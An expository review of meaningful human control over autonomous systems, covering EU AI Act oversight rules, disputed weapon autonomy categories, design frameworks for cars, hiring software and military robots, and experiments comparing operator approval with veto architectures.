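A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and that needs an outside assessment. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and the courts. Software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates is on the list. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a program that scores applicants on their personal characteristics will normally remain high-risk, even if a person approves the result.

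Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. These factors roughly match the conditions in the weapons model, but the Act does not set a fixed level of control for each combination. The provider identifies the oversight measures and builds them into the system or leaves them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to implement.

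Where appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Most of these abilities could support either approval or a veto. A recruiter who decides on every application needs to interpret scores and be free to ignore them, while a supervisor of factory robots has a greater need to be able to stop the system.

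The Act prescribes a particular architecture only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In the terms used for weapons, this is L3 with two approvers. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm, EU or national law can waive the second check if it considers the check disproportionate.

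The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. If it changes the system's purpose, it can take on the provider's duties too. The employer described earlier bought software to predict how many staff would leave, then used the predictions to choose whom to dismiss. The program may not have been high-risk if the vendor supplied it only for planning recruitment. But decisions about dismissal are on the Annex III list, so under Article 25 the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must now manage the system's risks, document how it works, have it assessed, and make sure people can oversee it. The original vendor has to help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its program into a high-risk system.

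These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 therefore will not apply to hiring software for about another year, and nobody can yet measure how well the article works.

### Categories that states dispute

These rules only work if people agree on which category a system belongs to. British military doctrine has described an autonomous weapon as one that understands "higher level intent and direction", which no existing weapon does. The American directive defines it as any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this definition arguably includes landmines, which the directive has to exclude explicitly. The meaning of "select"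 is also contested, and Sari (2026) devotes a paper to it.

A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 is hard to grade because the level depends on what counts as selecting the target. According to Outlook India's summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, operators directed the drone towards the station, and its software then picked out a specific target there, believed to be the propane tanks. The attack looks like L1 if the operators selected the target by choosing the station, but like L5 if the software selected it by choosing the tanks. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a missile salvo against a particular line of military tanks as L1, even though the missiles divide the tanks between themselves, because the operator's order was so precise. Whether "that petrol station" is equally precise is debatable, and a state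 accused of breaking the rules would argue that it is.

They can reply that their default limits the damage when states disagree. If states cannot agree whether a town is "structured", no exception applies and a person must choose the targets. This works for disputes about exceptions, but not for disputes about whether a person has chosen the target at all.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover targeting software, including some that the directive now leaves out. This change would also require agreement on which software counts, since even a program that only sorts satellite images influences targeting.

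### One machine, several uses

A machine can also move between categories while in use. The ship's gun may face a missile one minute and a crewed aircraft the next, so its required level changes from L4 to L3, and someone has to make sure the weapon's actual level changes too. The best solution is to attach the rules to each use rather than to the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini do this, and the directive partly does it by reviewing weapons that have both kinds of mode. The AI Act relies on the provider's stated purpose, but it also covers foreseeable misuse and makes deployers responsible for some changes. It is harder to apply to general-purpose systems, whose makers may not have one particular use in mind.

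Changes in how the machine works can be harder to spot. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. The army updates the software, perhaps within hours. The mission and the town are the same, but the new software may mistake something harmless for a disguised tank. The directive requires a new senior review only if the algorithms differ substantially, and a unit under attack has a strong incentive to decide that they don't. States could approve a range of updates in advance and require fresh tests for anything outside it, but a new enemy disguise may soon require an update outside that range.

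### Oversight on paper

A law can require a company to make oversight possible, but this does not ensure that anyone oversees well. Suppose a provider gives recruiters clear explanations and an easy way to reject a score, and the employer assigns trained staff with full authority to use it. If the software then sends them more recommendations than they have time to review, they will barely look at each one. The employer might still be in breach of the Act, which requires it to give overseers the necessary "support", and that could reasonably include time. But the Act does not specify how much time, so regulators or courts will have to decide.

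Some evidence of the gap between guidance and practice comes from the Pentagon, which adopted six principles for "responsible AI" in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agency asked ten officials about ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles could hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February.

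Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The principles were also issued as a memo, which the director of the review noted lacks the force of a department instruction. Defenders of explicit rules can fairly argue that this supports making them binding. Amoroso and Tamburrini would go further and put training, understandable displays and verification into a treaty alongside the required levels of control, and oblige states to notify each other of every exception they want to use. Another government could then challenge an exception, but it would find it much harder to check whether the operator had looked at the target before approving it.

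## How designers turn these distinctions into requirements

Laws and treaties leave many details of control to a system's designers. For example, a rule may require that a car's driver be able to intervene, but designers must still decide how much warning the driver gets and what the car does if the driver has fallen asleep.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues try to help with such decisions in *Meaningful human control* (2021). They start from tracking and tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, which raise awkward questions for engineers. If a system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, who are those people, and must every machine recognise moral reasons? A group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions and sorted their ideas into four properties. As in the original account,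 the system includes its users.

They apply the properties to two invented cases. One is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver need not hold the wheel but must stay alert and take over when prompted by a message and a loud signal. The car does not check whether the driver is alert, and the manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone. The other is hiring software that scores recorded video interviews. It was trained on current employees' interviews and performance reviews to infer traits such as creativity from facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who pass. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation.

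### A permitted domain with moral limits

Engineers who work on self-driving cars already specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add a moral operational design domain, the situations in which a system can work and morally ought to be allowed to. Everybody knows that it is acceptable to drive in a nail with a hammer but not to injure a person with it. People may not know which uses of a complex AI system are acceptable, so its designers should state them explicitly.

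To define the domain, a team lists the objects, people and relationships in the setting, then uses earlier cases, interviews and workshops to find out which moral reasons apply. For the car, these might include avoiding accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence. An employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while candidates may care about how they present themselves. Some of these reasons conflict. Recorded interviews let an employer consider far more people, but candidates talking to a camera cannot see when an answer has confused the interviewer, so they miss the chance to rephrase it.

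The team then has to keep the system inside the domain. Good methods exist for enforcing physical limits. Geofencing keeps a drone out of a forbidden area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are much harder to enforce. Designers could try to guarantee that the probability of a bad outcome stays below some threshold, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that such guarantees may not hold in the real world, and people disagree about which outcomes are bad. They expect the boundaries to stay blurred and want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from them. People may also decide that an AI system is unacceptable in some settings. An employer might conclude that there is no acceptable way to infer creativity from faces.

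### Compatible pictures of the task

The second property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other. A driver's representation is a mental model of what the car will do, and the car's is whatever its software stores or has learned about the driver and the road. A mismatch can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. For example, nobody is steering if the car has handed control to the driver but the driver thinks the car is still steering.

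Designers have to decide how much people and machines must represent about each other. A car approaching a pedestrian may need only the person's position and direction, or it may also need to estimate their age and intentions. A method called co-active design helps a team work out what people and machines must be able to observe and predict about each other, and what they must communicate and when. A car might begin a manoeuvre gently, to check that the driver has noticed, before committing to it. Software can infer what people want from what they do, but people do not always act on their preferences. Someone who brakes late every morning may do so because they are tired, not because they like braking late.

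In hiring, the most important representation is the meaning of competence. The employer and candidates may agree that a job needs creativity, while the software measures something else, such as facial expressions that happened to be common among employees with good reviews.

### Responsibility matched to authority and ability

The third property uses an ordering from research on how people and machines cooperate:

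responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. This ordering is a useful check on each person's role, even though responsibility, authority and ability can't be measured on one scale. The driver in the example has full authority to brake and steer. But a driver who has lost track of the traffic is much less able to control the vehicle, so it would be wrong to give that driver all the responsibility.

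Ability includes tools and time as well as skill. A driver cannot steer a car without a steering wheel, and is unlikely to avoid a crash if the alarm sounds in the last second. An employer who received the scores only after the selection had finished could not control it. A manager who signs every recommendation without examining the candidates has authority but does not use the ability that should go with it.

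A team that finds a mismatch between a person's responsibility and ability can increase the ability, for example with training or earlier warnings, or move some of the responsibility to someone else. It can also use shared control, in which the person and the machine steer at the same time, so the person never stops driving completely. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend checking abilities again after release because they change. For example, drivers with steering assistance may start to speed, and software may run in conditions that differ from those it was trained on.

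### Links from actions to people

The fourth property requires explicit links between the machine's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Without these links, investigators could be unable to find out which human decision led to an accident, even if the system had the first three properties. A forward link means anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means people can readily identify the decisions behind an outcome. This property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, because outsiders must be able to inspect the links.

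Teams can create backward links by recording decisions about design, use and policy. For forward links, they can draw a value hierarchy, which connects a broad value to a specific norm and then to a technical requirement. In the hiring case, fairness might lead to the norm that only job-relevant skills count, and then to the requirement that the software ignore facial expressions. A developer who later wants to remove that requirement can see which value it protects. Explanations can also help. For example, a car that has pulled over at a crash can remind its driver of the duty to help.

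Records are less useful when many people and technologies contribute to an outcome. A log might show that a manager raised the pass mark in March, but not whether a rejected candidate failed because of the pass mark, the training data or a poor camera.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system that completely lacks any one of them is not under such control. Each property comes in degrees, and they leave open how much of it a particular system needs.

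### People further from the machine

A team that focuses on the car and its driver may forget the people who write its updates or train its users. To address this, Calvert (2025) derives nine principles in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* by comparing work on weapons, driving and healthcare with related ideas, such as certifying operators and making AI decisions contestable.

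Two of the principles are tracking and tracing. Under the others, a team should distinguish people close to the machine from those with a more distant influence, consider the whole system and how its parts interact, and both design for control and evaluate it after release. The team should also plan how the system and its users will improve, involve a broad range of stakeholders, make clear who does what when people and machines share control, and provide redundancy, meaning a backup for when something fails. Calvert notes that redundancy was missing from the theory of meaningful human control.

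Calvert's framework maps who and what can influence the machine. The machine and its user are at the centre, with any remote supervisor at the edge of this inner group. Designers, manufacturers, trainers and the physical surroundings come next, and governments, regulators and society are furthest out. The framework also distinguishes "proximal updating", which happens through experience, from "distal updating", which someone decides to make. A driver getting used to the car or its software learning is proximal, while a manufacturer sending new software or a regulator requiring a course is distal. The two can work against each other. For example, a software update may change when a car brakes after its driver has spent a year learning the old behaviour.

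A team using the framework identifies the parts of the system and describes who controls it from nearby and from further away. The team follows the chain of control to look for gaps and backups, and works out how the machine will respond to human reasons. It then adds the laws and risks of its own field and checks the result with the people involved. For software that diagnoses patients, Calvert suggests stating whether the physician, hospital or supplier has ultimate responsibility, requiring a physician to approve each diagnosis before treatment, and alerting the physician when the software's confidence is low.

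The framework is most useful for finding people a team has overlooked. It helps less with tracking, because Calvert leaves it to AI engineers to work out how to make a machine respond to human reasons. The hospital example also ends with a familiar architecture, in which a physician approves each diagnosis, and Calvert does not calculate whether the physician would have time to review them all.

### Design solutions for military teams

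van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, use a stricter rule, under which people make all moral decisions and machines make none. They count any decision that affects human values as moral, including one that affects privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits its target. They describe three ways to design for this.

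The simplest requirement is to restrict autonomy to certain settings. Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by the company Thales, fires autonomously only in open water at fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and the targets are easy to identify. Such limits form part of the gun's moral operational design domain. If no setting is acceptable, the domain is empty and the system should not be used. Restrictions also mean that people lose the machine's benefits elsewhere. If a robot has to stay out of a town, for example, soldiers may have to enter the line of fire instead.

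Designers can also improve how people and machines work together. The chapter uses "team design patterns", which are simple diagrams of who performs the moral and non-moral tasks and in what order. Suppose a drone is surveying an area at low altitude, where it could invade civilians' privacy. In one pattern, a person watches and takes over if civilians appear. This keeps the decision with someone who can see the situation, but that person has to stay attentive. In another pattern, a person decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone obeys. This takes less attention but more foresight. A combined pattern uses both advance instructions and a person watching during the flight, which protects civilians better but requires both foresight and attention.

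The most controversial solution is artificial morality, in which the drone itself decides how low to fly. Van Diggelen and colleagues report general agreement that the technology was still at an early stage, and that some people consider it incompatible with meaningful human control. A more limited version only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person. The operator would not have to watch constantly, but if the drone failed to detect the civilians, it would not refer the decision to anyone.

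A later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), describes five broader patterns.

| Pattern | How people control the machine | Main demands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises it | Awareness of the situation; a reliable link | A small reconnaissance drone |
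| Distributed real-time | Several people share the work | A complete picture across the team; good communication | The crew of a Reaper drone |
| Prior | Someone gives precise instructions beforehand | Foresight; predictable surroundings | The Harpy, which searches for a radar for up to two hours |
| Goal-based | Someone sets a goal and the machine chooses its actions | Foresight; an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | A navigation system |
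| Teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to | Justified trust; a machine capable of teamwork | Soldiers and robots searching a house |

The patterns lower in the table generally need more sophisticated technology and make it harder to assign responsibility. Designers should therefore have a compelling reason to use them, such as a task that is too fast for people, a need for radio silence, a poor connection, or too many machines to direct individually. The patterns higher up are better suited to unpredictable and risky tasks. For example, a fictional swarm of drones that hunts people from photographs of their faces is unsuited to the goal-based pattern because its operator probably could not predict how it would treat bystanders or someone who looks like the target.

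van Diggelen and colleagues considered the teaming pattern "not yet feasible" in 2025. Some parts of it have become easier since then. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* describes a planner that uses language models to coordinate several robots and lets operators change the objectives in ordinary language during a task. That helps with communication, but people would still need good grounds for trusting the robots when nobody is talking to them.

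### Variable autonomy and the handover problem

A system with variable autonomy can change its architecture while it runs. Control can move anywhere between a person who operates everything and a machine that operates alone. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, recommend this as a way to keep meaningful human control without requiring constant attention. Designers have to specify which parts of the machine's autonomy can change (such as its permissions, tasks or access to information), when they can change, and whether only a person can change them or the machine can too. Methnani and colleagues think this supports accountability, because designers must decide who has which role before they can write rules for transferring control.

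One paper applies variable autonomy to the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending software. Some men received much higher credit limits than their wives, even when the wives had better credit scores. Apple's representatives could not explain the decisions, and applicants had to wait six months before they could appeal. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to customers. With variable autonomy, a disputed decision would pass to a person who could inspect the system and change the result. This seems sensible, although an ordinary appeals process with enough authority could achieve much the same.

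The case for variable autonomy is stronger in robotics. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots (2019)* reports experiments in which people guided a remote robot through a maze-like arena. In various circumstances, letting operators switch between steering the robot and having it drive itself worked better than keeping it in either mode throughout. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, concludes that whether more autonomy helps or hurts depends partly on how people and machines share control and how smoothly responsibility moves between them.

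When control switches to a person, they may not respond, or may respond without understanding what is happening. A screen full of information can make this worse. Methnani and colleagues suggest that designers consider "neglect tolerance", or how well a system performs when nobody attends to it. They would sometimes let the machine take control from a person who is unresponsive or under extreme stress. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against cars that unexpectedly hand a difficult traffic situation to the driver, who is then blamed for the system's bad design.

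Drivers who rarely take over may also get worse at it, as Bainbridge warned. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance (2026)* criticises research on variable autonomy for assuming that people always have this ability. If it fades, designers have to provide a button that returns control and also keep people capable of using it.

### One design from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to build a car that drives itself on motorways and then hands back control. The design below, including its numbers, is invented but follows the methods above.

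The car's intended purpose is to carry commuters along motorways at up to 90 km/h while they read or work, and to return control to them before the motorway section ends. Its advertisements must describe the same use as its manual, which they did not in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' example.

The team wants human control for safety and for responsibility. For safety, the driver should be given only tasks that a driver can do well. For responsibility, somebody must be answerable for the car's behaviour at every moment and understand it well enough for that to be fair.

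The team then interviews the people the car will affect. Commuters want plenty of notice before they have to drive. Road workers want the car to slow down early, and ambulance crews want it to move out of their way. Older drivers value the independence the car gives them, but some need longer to take over. Motorcyclists worry that the car will fail to detect them.

These reasons help set the permitted domain. The car can drive itself only in reasonable weather, on motorways with clear lane markings and a hard shoulder where it can stop, and where the road authority supplies live information about roadworks. Some limits are purely moral. The car might drive well with a drunk or sleeping person behind the wheel, but it should not set off, because nobody could take over. Geofencing enforces the limits on roads, and a camera checks that the driver is awake.

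The most important number is the warning time:

warning time ≥ time for the driver to get ready + time for the car to stop safely if the driver does not

In the team's trials, the slowest drivers need 15 seconds to put down what they are doing and understand the traffic. The car needs another 20 seconds to reach the hard shoulder and stop, so it must give at least 35 seconds' warning, during which it could travel 875 metres. It can easily give this warning before a planned exit, because the exit is on its map. But its sensors detect only the next 200 metres of road, which the car covers in 8 seconds at full speed. If it meets roadworks that are missing from the map, it cannot hand over to the driver in time and has to slow down or stop by itself.

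This number depends on which drivers the team designs for. If the team includes people who need 25 seconds to get ready, the warning must last 45 seconds, or 1,125 metres. The car might then be unable to operate on short stretches between junctions, so the team has to decide whether including more drivers is worth excluding those roads.

The architecture changes during the trip. On the motorway, the driver can take over at any time but does not have to watch the road. Near the end, the car requests a handover and keeps steering until the driver has looked at the road, taken the wheel and confirmed with a button. If the driver does not confirm, the car stops on the hard shoulder. In an emergency, the driver can take over just by steering or braking. These rules are meant to prevent moments when neither the driver nor the car is steering.

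The hardest case is an error that the car does not detect, such as failing to see a motorcyclist. A commuter who is reading will not notice either, so the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability rules out blaming the commuter. Requiring drivers to watch the road would contradict the car's intended purpose, so the team instead adds a second detection system that can brake independently, and the manufacturer accepts responsibility for errors that both systems miss. If the second system is not good enough, the team must change the car's purpose or abandon it.

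| Who | Information they need | Authority they need | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Who is driving now; when and why a handover will come | Take over or stop at any time | Staying fit to take over; driving after the handover |
| Manufacturer's safety manager | Near misses, takeover times, detection errors | Shrink the domain or withdraw software from every car | How the car drives itself |
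| Road authority | Where the cars operate; current roadworks | Close a road to the cars | Accurate road information |
| Regulator | Test results and accident records | Refuse or withdraw permission | The standard the car must meet |

To keep drivers in practice, the car occasionally requests a handover in light traffic, with much more warning than they need. The manager reviews how long drivers take to take over and lengthens the standard warning time if they become slower.

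The team also decides in advance which results would show that the design has failed. In the first test, drivers in a simulator watch a film until the car requests a handover. The design fails if the car leaves its domain without either a confirmed driver or a safe stop. The second test borrows a technique from *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated car silently followed a path towards a motorcyclist and drivers had to intervene to prevent a crash. In the team's test, the driver does nothing, and the design fails if the backup system does not prevent a collision. In the third test, an outsider receives the records of a staged accident. The design fails if the outsider cannot identify who approved the relevant limit, or if that person did not know they would have to answer for it.

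Passing these tests would not prove that the car is safe. Even if the backup system succeeded in all 300 staged failures, its true failure rate could be around 1%. The team would learn more from a single collision in the simulator, which would show that the car cannot yet do what its drivers rely on it to do.

### What people have tried

Several parts of these methods are already in use. Aircraft have flight envelope protection, the Goalkeeper gun has a restricted setting, and in cars with lane assistance, both the driver and the system steer. The Harpy has a maximum search time, so its operator has to predict the situation no more than two hours ahead. These products show that engineers can build the individual limits, but not that a design with all four properties gives people meaningful control.

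Trials with users have been small. Van Diggelen and colleagues asked eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The soldiers had to search for victims after an explosion damaged a block of flats, without knowing whether there would be another attack. Several wanted meaningful control without having to approve many of a robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers responded with new requirements to reduce communication and to show each robot's location and activities. A week later, the soldiers discussed which values mattered in the mission and how to balance them. The trial mainly tested ways of discovering requirements, because the team had not yet chosen specific design patterns to test.

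Researchers have also tried to connect variable autonomy with meaningful human control in firefighting. According to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Rotterdam's fire department already uses robots to explore and extinguish fires that are too dangerous for people.

Much of the rest is still a proposal. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not build the car or the hiring software they used as illustrations. Calvert's hospital is also an illustration. Methnani and colleagues applied variable autonomy to the Apple Card only on paper, and left a quantitative analysis of how best to transfer control for later.

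### Whether anyone can verify the properties

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, criticize meaningful human control as too general, more of a philosophy than a specific theory that people can act on. They suggest grading control by risk, so that AI can do data entry alone, people supervise it when it moderates content, and people make the final decision when it helps control a surgical robot. An inspector could check this scheme more easily than a general philosophy, but could not tell from it whether the surgeon had enough time or information to decide well. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly agree with the criticism. They say that their properties do not translate directly into design guidelines and that the right measures depend on the system.

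Researchers have started to develop such measures. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose measuring how much control people feel they have, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to make good moral decisions, and whether they afterwards consider the team's behaviour ethical. Calvert describes an earlier method for self-driving cars that scores how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. George and colleagues turned three of the four properties into questions for drivers, such as whether they felt responsible and had sufficient control, and compared the answers with how they drove. They did not test the remaining property, the moral operational design domain, and found only one of the 15 relationships they expected between answers and behaviour.

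Feeling in control is a poor substitute for being in control, because a driver may feel confident in a car that is about to fail. Measures of time and ability are more useful. Once a team has chosen a particular machine and purpose, it can turn a general property into a test. In the car example, "sufficient ability" becomes a driver who is ready within 15 seconds. The moral limits are harder to verify. A regulator can check that the car never leaves its permitted roads, but can't use a simulator to determine whether the manufacturer was right to exclude roads that some older drivers need.

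## Does approving each action give more control than watching with a veto?

Approval and a veto lead to the same result whenever the operator answers in time and would give the same answer in either role. Suppose a machine proposes 100 actions and its operator answers 90 of them in time. Of the other ten, nine are good and one is bad. Under approval none of the ten happens, and under a veto all of them do. For unanswered actions, approval is better if

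share that are bad × harm of a bad action > share that are good × cost of losing a good action

A drone strike on the wrong building could easily do more harm than nine missed strikes. But with emergency manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft, missing nine good ones would probably be much worse than allowing one bad one.

This calculation assumes that people judge equally well in both roles, which is doubtful. Approvers may get tired of answering, and supervisors may stop watching. Experiments therefore need to measure how often people fail to answer in time and whether having to approve each action changes what they notice.

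### Early experiments with drones

Most of the direct comparisons used simulated drones, because armed forces hoped that one person could look after several aircraft. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators search for targets with up to four vehicles under manual control, approval or a veto, and varied the quality of the computer's advice. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report that approval had clear advantages over both alternatives. But Ruff and other colleagues found no such difference in a second study in 2004.

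The veto did better in the next experiment. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They split the people into groups of three, and each group used one of four kinds of support. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, a quiet one with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13. These events included new threats, changed orders and system failures.

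| Support | What the computer provided | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets, times and next steps | The operator |
| Passive | The same information on a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested schedule changes | The operator |
| Super-active | The timeline | The drone, unless the operator used a veto in the 30 seconds before |

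No group in this experiment used pure approval, where the computer proposes a strike and waits for the operator to accept it. But in the first three groups, drones fired only on the operator's command, so comparing them with the veto group is still useful.

The veto group had the highest average score, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busy session it scored significantly higher than the active group, but not than the manual or passive groups. The active group's problems came mainly from its display. People kept rearranging the schedule in response to warnings about busy periods up to 15 minutes away, and neglected what the drones were doing at the time. The active group's scores therefore don't show that people should not fire the weapons themselves.

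The veto group also seemed to understand the current situation better, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked people questions during the mission, then discarded the answers because the answers didn't match observers' ratings. Those ratings partly reflected how long drones waited at targets unnoticed. A drone that fires by itself has less reason to wait, so the veto group had an advantage on this measure regardless of what its members noticed.

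The worst errors were strikes on targets that commanders had removed from the orders. The 2005 report describes these targets as friendly. A red message and a sound announced each removal. People made eight of these strikes, and the veto and manual groups made more than the other two. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat the veto group's errors as evidence of automation bias. They may be right, but the difference between the four groups was far from statistically significant (p = 0.878), so chance alone would often produce a difference this large. The manual group also made the same mistake, though it had no automatic firing to rely on.

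Workload had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight wrong strikes happened in the busy session. Each of the 12 people nominally had three chances to make this error in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were about 19% and 4%. One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four at once, missed six, and left one drone idle for nearly five minutes. Drones waited mostly because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them, which accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one.

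In *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) directly compared approval and a veto in an unmanned-aircraft simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background. Neither the choice between approval and a veto nor the participants' background made a significant difference to performance, workload or situational awareness. The result supports neither architecture over the other, but it does not show that they are equally good, because the experiment could have missed a real difference.

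Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Ruff's operators received advice of varying quality, so it was worth checking each suggestion before acting on it. The drones in the 2005 experiment fired only if they were armed, at the assigned target and within the permitted time. Automatic firing mostly saved the operator a routine step, and went wrong only when the orders changed. A veto should work well when the machine is reliable and the operator is busy with something else, and approval should work better when the machine's decisions are doubtful. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

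The display can also matter as much as the operator's role. Porat and colleagues had five experienced operators monitor the condition of five aircraft using a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine adding a sixth. The researchers then showed all the aircraft on the screen at once and marked any reading outside its normal range. A check now took two minutes, even with ten aircraft. Operators detected faults much sooner, noticing most within about five seconds, but still took around 13 minutes to find the cause. The same five people took part each time, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

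### Deadlines and takeover times

A veto is most attractive when there is little time to act. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern had six licensed pilots fly a simulated drone through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. A collision avoidance system told them to climb or descend when another aircraft came too close. Under manual control, the pilots entered the new altitude themselves. With the veto, the computer proposed the change, and the pilot could accept or reject it. If the pilot did neither within five seconds, the computer made the change.

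| Control | Average response time | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual route editing | 10.8 seconds | 74% |
| "Quick" altitude control | 12.2 seconds | 64% |
| Veto | 3.5 seconds | 90% |

Pilots of crewed aircraft are expected to respond within five seconds, so manual control was far too slow. But these results do not show that a veto is better than approval. Pilots with the veto answered 96% of the alerts. If the system had needed their approval to act and they had behaved the same way, the outcome would have changed for only about 4% of alerts. Much of the improvement probably came from having a manoeuvre ready to accept, which a system that requires approval can also offer.

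The choice would matter more on a real drone. Kenny and Fern note that a satellite link can add up to two seconds, which would push the average response past the five-second limit. A system that waited for approval would then often react too late. The computer's proposals always followed the collision avoidance instruction, so the experiment could not show whether pilots would have rejected a bad one.

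Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers' average takeover times ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or another device. They also responded faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment. A driver on the road may get no practice before the first real emergency, so averages from experiments with practice runs are probably too low.

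In their master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of a ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. In one mission, the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles and prompted the person to either let it continue or take over. In the other, it made every decision itself and nobody could intervene.

People felt more responsible for the mission when the vehicle asked them to decide than when they could only watch. Their average ratings were 3.85 and 2.94 out of 7, so even the higher one was slightly below the middle of the scale. They reported no significant increase in mental workload when asked to decide. Being asked therefore seems to help compared with having no power at all, but people with a veto might have felt just as responsible.

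People took 3.6 seconds on average to decide, but they didn't have to drive afterwards because each video ended once they had chosen. In the cases that Andersson and Othman analysed, the road was always clear. People took over from the vehicle 32% of the time when the drone had earlier shown an obstacle there, compared with 8% when the drone's view agreed with the vehicle's. The outdated picture therefore led to more unnecessary takeovers. If control were measured by counting interventions, these people would have appeared to exercise more of it.

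### Steering together

George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. Under haptic shared control, the driver can feel the car's steering through the wheel and correct it continuously. Under traded control, which is closer to a veto, the car steers until the driver turns the wheel firmly enough. The driver then has full control until shortly after they relax.

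The 24 drivers were aged 23 to 36, and most were students or researchers. They repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated drive, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist. Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, used less force on the wheel and left more time before a possible collision.

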